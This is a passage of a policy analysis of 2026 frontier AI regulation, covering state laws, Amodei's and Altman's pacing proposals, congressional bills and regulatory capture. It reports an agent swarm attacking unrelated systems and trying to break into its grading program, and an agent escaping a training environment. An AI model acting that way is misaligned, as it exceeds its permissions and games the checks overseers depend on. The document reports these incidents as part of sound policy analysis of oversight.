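According to Brookings, California started with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. This fits the case for disclosure rules when nobody knows when the danger will arrive, but there is little sign yet that disclosure has supplied that evidence. When Amodei argued in June 2026 that the risks had become undeniable, his main example was Anthropic's own Mythos model. He cited nothing that another company had disclosed under SB 53, which had been in force for about five months.

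New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, much like SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law mostly follows SB 53, though it requires incident reports within 72 hours. The bill also lost a requirement for outside audits during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

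SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, revived the idea of mandatory audits and made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the technology industry's campaign against the bill, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Latham & Watkins reports that the audits begin in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, and that penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

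The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. They could still catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, which the public has no other reliable way to discover. But if a company has promised very little, the auditors can confirm only that it kept those few promises.

Lawyers describe the combined effect of these laws differently. Levi and colleagues see Illinois as adding to a patchwork of state AI rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states use the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Both can be right, because the states have converged on frontier models but still differ in their laws on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes. The objection to a patchwork is therefore now fairly weak for frontier models.

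The American laws leave those present harms to separate statutes, so only the EU has tried to cover them in the same act as the most capable models:

| Law | Main trigger | Present harms covered | Future-capability risks covered | Time from proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Type of use; 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties on models | Bias and errors in hiring, credit, education and policing; deepfakes; sexual images made without consent | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | 4 years 3 months for general-purpose models; 6 years 7 months for uses such as hiring |
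| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | None directly | Weapons, cyberattack, grave harm by models acting with little oversight | Vetoed after 8 months |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | None directly | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | None directly | Much the same as SB 53 | About 22 months |
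| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53 | None directly | Weapons, autonomous attacks, loss of control | About a year from early 2026, when Anthropic backed it; two years for audits |

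## 2026: from disclosure rules to required testing and limits on pace

Anthropic had backed the Illinois law, but by the time the governor signed it in July 2026, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. In June he had asked Congress to require outside testing and to let the government block dangerous models. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, and on 30 November he outlined a federal law that would cover both testing and pace. Altman, Hassabis and Musk moved toward similar positions but gave less detail.

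### Mythos and the June proposal

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026, citing a large increase in its hacking ability. The company gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

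Amodei took Mythos as proof that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". Epoch's finding supports a narrower claim, since an ability that arrives seven months ahead of trend is early but still foreseeable. Even so, an existing model could now do what Amodei had described to senators in 2023 only as a possibility, so legislators no longer had to rely on a forecast.

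His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, took aviation as its model. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs before airlines may fly them, and can ground a design that proves unsafe. Amodei wanted a similar sequence for AI:

1. A developer trains a model with more computation than a set threshold.
2. A qualified outside tester measures its risk in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
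3. If the risk is unacceptable, the government can block the release, or reverse it if customers already have the model.
4. The developer protects the model's weights from theft and promptly reports any safety incident in the four areas.

The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism, because an official who can block a product can use that power to punish a company.

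The comparison with aviation has limits. Aircraft inspectors base their standards on decades of crash investigations, and AI testers have nothing similar. Regulators also could not reverse the release of an open-weight model, so they would have to rely entirely on testing before release.

Amodei deliberately proposed nothing beyond these measures. He wrote that even they had been difficult to design in 2024, and that governments should deal with the dangers emerging today while preparing to tighten the rules quickly. The essay did not propose a limit on how fast developers could improve their models, but Amodei asked for one three months later.

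### Three company plans and a letter from employees

Hassabis and Altman published their own plans within about five weeks of Amodei's. According to Constantin, all three wanted independent testers to evaluate frontier models before release, instead of relying on companies to report on themselves. They wanted a single body to set standards, certify that developers met them and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They expected the United States to lead, and justified their plans by citing national security threats they thought were close, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of them asked for broad regulation of AI products.

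They disagreed about how much of this power the government should hold. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release. A standards body that relies on its members' consent can do little if a member refuses to comply. But a government that can block any model might sometimes block one for bad reasons.

Testing before release does not help much if the danger arises inside the company, while one model is helping to build the next. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies addressed this problem in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories cite the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research, and admit that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. Their main request, quoted by Fist and Khan, was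 for the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The employees were asking for the ability to slow down later, and left open whether anyone should do so. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Musk had made part of this argument in 2017, when he said that no company could slow down alone. Suppose three developers each promise to spend half as much computation on new models. None can see inside the others' data centres, so each has reason to suspect that its rivals are cheating, and to cheat first. Inspectors or reliable records of chip use could remove that suspicion, but governments would need to develop such methods before a crisis.

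OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the number of signatories later passed 1,300.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei thought a slowdown was fundamentally impossible. He reasoned that autocracies would continue without restraint if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*). But on 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a slowdown.

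One reason Amodei gave was that AI systems were increasingly helping to create their successors. He wrote that this was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a system would improve itself without human involvement, which no model can yet do. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which largely supports Amodei's account. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI.

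The other reason was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which METR investigated in August. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei attributes this to the agents' limited abilities and argues that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. This is why he fears a hijacked internet within 6 to 12 months. His reasoning assumes that developers will not have corrected these tendencies by then, although the incident gave them a strong reason to try. This is more plausible if capabilities really are improving twice as fast as before, because developers then have less time to make corrections between generations.

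Amodei also rejects the view that only OpenAI had a problem, since milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Melanie Mitchell argued that careless engineers were to blame. Even if she is right, Amodei's first proposed remedy, an outside inspector working on site, would be a fairly good safeguard against carelessness.

#### What developers would do with more time

Amodei still thinks the call for a pause in March 2023 made little sense, because he could not see what developers would have done with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were incapable of serious deception or hacking, so researchers could not have used them to learn how to prevent such behavior. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year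 or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it well.

This is a good argument about what laboratories could have done with a pause in 2023, but it leaves out governments. Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and legislators could have used six extra months in 2023 to hire inspectors and fund research on testing, which he asked the Senate for in July of that year.

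### The three steps of September

Amodei's plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outsiders lasting access, much like that of its own employees.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
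3. **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

Evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Similarly, bank supervisors sometimes work inside the firms they oversee. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

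Embedded evaluators would fill a gap in the disclosure laws of California and New York, which leave the public to learn about developers mainly from the developers themselves. They would also make promises about pace credible, since they could see whether a training run had stopped. But an evaluator with full access may still be unable to tell the public what it learns, as METR found when it assessed Anthropic that autumn.

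Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so a pact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to improve their models more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei therefore thinks some kinds of coordination need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A company can take its own safety measures without either, but companies would probably need one or the other to agree on a joint limit on progress.

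Amodei described several levels of ambition for international agreements. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and he compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison is weaker on verification, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot show what the chips in a data centre are computing.

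### Agreement in a day, and a voluntary accord

Musk wrote that "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. This surprised Berkowitz because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he had personally signed the 2023 pause letter. Altman agreed soon afterwards that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed "working through". Of the three, only Altman made a promise that outsiders could later check, which was that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators.

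On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen describe it as a promise to police themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits it with recommending industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. This would be an improvement on the 2023 White House commitments, which included no way to hold companies to them. But companies can withdraw from a voluntary accord. VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's September essay without a new law or any real enforcement.

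The White House's task force on superintelligence has since pressed frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

### The two proposals of 30 November

By the end of November Amodei had concluded that voluntary steps could not be enough. He wrote that even if Anthropic and most other frontier developers operated safely, a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public. He therefore outlined a law based on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

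1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or begins to use one internally. It also discloses serious incidents, and shares sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. **Testing.** A government agency or a licensed organization tests every frontier model for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other matters of national security.
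3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** One way to set it would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help to build later ones.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. The biggest change by November was that he also wanted it to be able to stop training and internal use, under a defined procedure that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This follows from his worry about self-improvement, because a model that speeds up AI research has its main effect before any customer sees it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required an assessment before a developer used a new model internally. In 2024 Anthropic objected to enforcing that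 bill before harm occurred, but Amodei was now asking Congress for a broader power to intervene before harm.

His fifth principle, which Ortutay quotes, would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". If developers improve their safeguards quickly, the rule would delay them very little.

#### A ceiling that can rise

Altman and Brockman published their proposal the same day. They wanted all frontier developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

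| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | How fast AI improves | How far AI may exceed people |
| How a developer passes a threshold | By matching new capabilities with better safety and security | By showing that its safeguards are sufficient |
| Measure | Tests for specific dangers | Perplexity, a score for predicting text |
| Figure | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | None |
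| Enforcement | Government can block training, internal use and release | None named |

The two proposals reflect different ideas about the danger. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", so developers mainly need time to make them well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without arguing for it. Altman and Brockman warn that people may be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning it has exactly the goals its makers intended. If they are right, a slower pace only postpones the problem, and people also need a ceiling.

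The ceiling needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity. To calculate it, researchers take a passage of *N* words and record the probability *p*ᵢ that the model gave to each word before seeing it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were picking at random from 20 words. A better model has a lower score. OpenAI calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

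Perplexity has some advantages as a legal measure because it is easy to calculate and changes gradually, whereas a model can go from failing an exam to passing it within one generation. But developers add many of the most worrying skills after a model has learned to predict text, by rewarding it for completing tasks or letting it compute for longer, and perplexity may not reflect these gains. Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. Language models already predict the next word better than people do, but this is little evidence of whether people can control them. Altman and Brockman partly avoid this problem by proposing that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This threshold is closer to the real concern, though it would need its own test.

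A workable rule would need both an inspectorate and a unit for measuring capability. The plan that the same two men published with Ilya Sutskever in 2023 included an inspectorate but no such unit. The 2026 plan has a possible unit but omits the inspectorate.

### What the companies did without a law

Both companies said they had already paused or delayed some of their own work. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive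 cost".

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds Altman's alarm comical because he runs one of the few companies that could do something about it. The pauses show that a developer can slow down alone for a while. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that paused for much longer could therefore expect to fall behind, which is why Amodei and Altman want rules that apply to everyone.

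Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the law, and attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. Anthropic's wording covers only research on capabilities, so the new model could apparently help with safety research from the first day. In practice, the two kinds of research are hard to separate. For example, a tool that finds errors in training data makes a model both safer and more capable.

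### How much time a waiting period would buy

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14 days are absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow down to about 50, but revised this to 85 after reading the sequel. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Even if each 14-day wait delayed progress by its full length, six waits would add only 84 days.

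The real delay could be shorter still. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they already use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

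So a 60-day wait produces about two days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining one year would require a wait of nearly six months after every new AI model, and probably more, because longer waits gain less per day. These figures depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and different assumptions could give quite different numbers. But the explanation for the small effect is convincing without the exact figures, and the delay from a 60-day wait falls well short of the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

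Besides imposing a waiting period, Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a model whose safeguards had not kept up. The wait would also give people time to examine a model before it influences its successor. Even two weeks could be enough to discover that a model sabotages the code it writes. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction without shutting down the reactor.

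#### The Chinese limit

A larger obstacle is China. Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, those countries will overtake them. In November he said that American developers were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Together, these statements mean that the US could not safely gain the full year or two through domestic rules alone.

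Amodei's answer is to lengthen the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stopping Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely, protecting model weights from theft, and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Slower progress on the most advanced American models would also slow Chinese developers if they depend heavily on copying those models, but nobody knows how much of their progress comes from copying.

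Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks domestic measures cannot make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that researchers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. That is far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Much of their disagreement is about how long the safety research will take, which nobody can yet measure. The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk, and Amodei welcomed a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents.

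### The response in Washington

President Trump's statements on AI risk and regulation have varied. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

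His administration had already been controlling the most advanced models. Fortune reported in July that the administration had spent two months restricting some and selectively allowing the release of others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The US was therefore blocking models before Congress had decided when that should be allowed. This strengthens the case for Amodei's defined procedure, even for people who don't want more blocking overall.

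By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they require:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
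| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some harm that models cause, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act comes close to the licensing agency Altman requested in 2023, and to the prior approval he called "disastrous" in 2025. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's five principles, because it includes embedded evaluators and a limit on pace. But most of its measures would start 18 months after the president signed it. If AI's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, and models could finish tasks 32 times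 as long as at signing.

Congress has also changed its attitude to state laws. In early June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Trahan as a co-sponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the Act would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had been circulating a bill that would have overridden some. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that bill much weaker than the FRONTIER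 Act.

Any of these proposals would have to start again in the new Congress in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the administration to veto whatever Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the results of doing nothing.

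So far, she has only limited support among conservatives. Terry (2026) writes in *National Review*, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks called them regulatory capture.

### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the US and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Hassabis endorsed the idea the same day and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right".

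The compact would go further than the Bletchley Declaration if members agreed to let independent experts check their developers. That will be difficult because the G20 works by consensus, and any member, including a US government that opposes robust regulation, can resist a text it dislikes. A short statement that humans must stay in control would be much easier to negotiate, but it would require little of anyone, like the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

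Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee had called for a law in September. If those principles take years to negotiate, Britain could go without binding rules of its own in the meantime.

### Jobs, surveillance and other present harms

Among the leaders' 2026 proposals, Amodei's June essay gives the most attention to harm beyond weapons, hacking and loss of control. He thinks AI may cause lasting job losses, and wants governments to start by measuring them properly. He also suggests training grants, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would support long-term payments to a large part of the workforce, perhaps through a universal basic income. Taxes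 on the relevant companies or on capital gains could fund these payments.

Amodei points out that US authorities can buy personal data that people have given to private companies and analyse it in bulk. They could do this before modern AI, but AI makes the data far more revealing. He wants Congress to close this loophole. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI as capable as the system the government uses against them.

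These ideas address both current harms, such as data purchases, and predicted ones, such as mass unemployment from AI. But Amodei keeps all of them separate from the system for testing frontier models. Anthropic's legislative framework, published with the essay, would leave matters such as child safety and consumer protection to the states. So Amodei accepts that governments should deal with present and future dangers at the same time, but through different laws and institutions.

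The proposals of 30 November are narrower. Amodei's testing principle covers biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, and Altman and Brockman's two principles apply to superintelligence. Neither proposal would directly help someone denied a loan because of a faulty program. Parthasarathy expects Democrats to concentrate on national security and on AI that can hack banks and governments, though she also sees some hope for a national privacy law. Such a law would probably protect more people from today's surveillance than any of the frontier bills.

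Some provisions could still address both present and future risks. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If a current agent broke into a hospital's computers and disrupted its appointments, the hospital could sue the developer, which would then have a reason to fix the fault before a more capable agent repeated it. Incident reports and embedded evaluators could also help with both kinds of risk, if legislators allowed evaluators to look for discrimination and faulty advice as well as catastrophic risks.

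## Whether the calls for regulation serve the companies' own interests

Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He said the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Others suspect the companies of simple self-interest. In September, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, examined what the companies had to gain from their warnings. It pointed to their political goals before the US midterm elections and to the money their investors stood to make when the companies listed their shares.

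There are four common explanations for the calls for regulation. They can all be partly true, since someone can fear a technology and still want to profit from it. But they lead to different expectations about which rules a company will support:

| Explanation | Why a company asks for rules | Rules it should support | Rules it should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear | Its leaders think their systems could cause a disaster | Strict ones, even if they cost the company a lot | Ones too weak to reduce the danger |
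| A race | No company can afford to slow down alone | Ones that bind every serious rival and that outsiders can verify | Ones that bind it but not its rivals |
| Regulatory capture | Rules can hurt rivals more, or prevent stricter rules | Costly duties with no exemption for small firms, or weak rules that override strong ones | Strict duties on the largest firms only |
| Publicity | A dangerous product sounds powerful | Vague or distant ones | Any that delay its products |

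### Slowing down only if everyone must

The race explanation needs neither unusual virtue nor a plot. Suppose two firms, A and B, share a market worth 10 units. If they develop AI at the same speed, each earns 5. If one races while the other slows down, the racer earns 9 and the other earns 1. Each firm that races also creates a danger that costs both firms 2 units on average. Their results after subtracting the danger are:

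| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Firm A is 2 units better off racing whatever firm B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 unit each, although they would get 5 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that fined a racing firm 3 units would make slowing down the better choice for each firm and leave both 4 units better off, so they would have good reason to ask for it even though it restricts them.

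The example also helps explain why executives who are so afraid don't stop. Racing brings a firm 4 extra units of revenue and raises its own losses from the danger by 2. If its racing raised those losses by more than 4, it would slow down regardless of what its rival did. An executive who keeps building while asking for a law must therefore think that stopping alone would do little to reduce the danger, or must not be that afraid. Amodei takes the first view because he expects others to continue. He may be right, but the belief is also convenient for someone who runs an AI company.

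If companies are worried about a race, they should want rules that constrain foreign competitors too. Amodei does want to restrict chip exports to China and crack down on Chinese developers who train their models on American models' answers. But these measures would also protect American companies from cheaper competition, so his support for them is about as consistent with regulatory capture as with worry about a race.

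### How a costly rule can raise profits

Economists call the mechanism behind Sacks's charge "raising rivals' costs". A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more.

Suppose a law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $20 million a year on tests and audits. This is 0.2% of sales for a company with sales of $10 billion. Ten small rivals each have sales of $40 million and a profit of $8 million, so the law leaves each with a loss of $12 million, and all ten close. If half of their combined sales, or $200 million a year, moves to the large company, and it keeps 30% of that as profit, it gains $60 million, or $40 million after paying for its own tests and audits.

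If the law exempts firms with sales below $500 million, the small rivals survive and the large company simply loses $20 million. The company's position on exemptions is therefore a good test of whether it wants the law in order to hurt small competitors.

Anthropic does fairly well on this test. Amodei's June proposal applied only to models above a compute threshold, and in 2024 the company asked California to let officials raise the state's threshold but not lower it. It also backed disclosure laws like California's SB 53, whose most extensive requirements apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

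Sacks's example of custom models involves a different cost, which a company pays for each model. If testing costs $2 million per model, a laboratory with three models pays $6 million, while a software company that has adapted 200 small models for its customers pays $400 million. That would be ruinous, but a compute threshold would exempt nearly all of those models. The objection would be much stronger against a capability threshold, which could cover a small model that had learned dangerous skills from a larger one. Safety advocates have good reasons to want such models covered, so protecting small firms can conflict with reducing the danger.

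A medium-sized developer that trains frontier models would not be exempt, but $20 million is only 2% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. A slow or unpredictable regulator might hurt such a developer more than the price of an audit would.

### What researchers have found about industry influence

Capture can also make rules weaker. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes good laws that companies helped write and bad laws that legislators wrote without industry's help.

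Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition. One of them said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Another thought AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is out of date, since the leading developers now have large markets to defend.

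Some interviewees gave less flattering reasons for companies' support of regulation. One, a former congressional staffer, suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up while it spends nothing more. This is a milder way of raising rivals' costs. When Anthropic asks for mandatory outside testing, which it already pays for, a legislator can't tell whether it is trying to spread a good practice or raise its competitors' costs.

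Companies can influence policy in many ways besides lobbying. Experts brought up agenda-setting, such as deciding which harms get discussed, in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academics in 10. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a harsher view and call capture an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from private meetings with regulators to contentious readings of existing law, and found 249 instances by searching 100 news articles by hand. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating.

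A count of instances in selected news stories does not show how often companies succeed, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. But nearly all the arguments they found are for less regulation. Together with the earlier interviews, this suggests that industry pushes for weaker rules more often than for the heavy ones Sacks describes.

Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture because the companies and investors making them would themselves benefit from lighter rules. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a presidential adviser, which is a reason to check the numbers behind his argument about fixed costs, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

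### Lobbying and political money

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe fits the pattern of asking for strict rules later and light ones now. In September 2022 the company argued in a paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The same month he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. *Time* magazine published the 2022 paper that June.

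The paper's argument was fairly reasonable, since GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. But accepting it would have left most of the duties with the companies that built products on the model, which knew far less about it than OpenAI did. Ordinary commercial interest easily explains why a company would resist duties on its current products, while sincere fear of superintelligence does not. Others also lobbied on this point, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's paper influenced the final law.

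The AI industry is divided in its political donations. Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg have put tens of millions of dollars into political campaigning for "industry-friendly policies". Leading the Future, a group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

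Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with the proposal he and Altman published in November 2026 for a ceiling on superintelligence. Leading the Future says it wants one national standard instead of different state laws, which would suit a company worried about a race. But the RAISE Act applies to every large developer that offers frontier models in New York, so it would not have put OpenAI at a disadvantage against its American rivals. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI's policy may differ from his views.

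Anthropic's gift is better evidence of consistency, since the company was paying to elect people who might regulate it. But it may also have wanted influence over how they regulate it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

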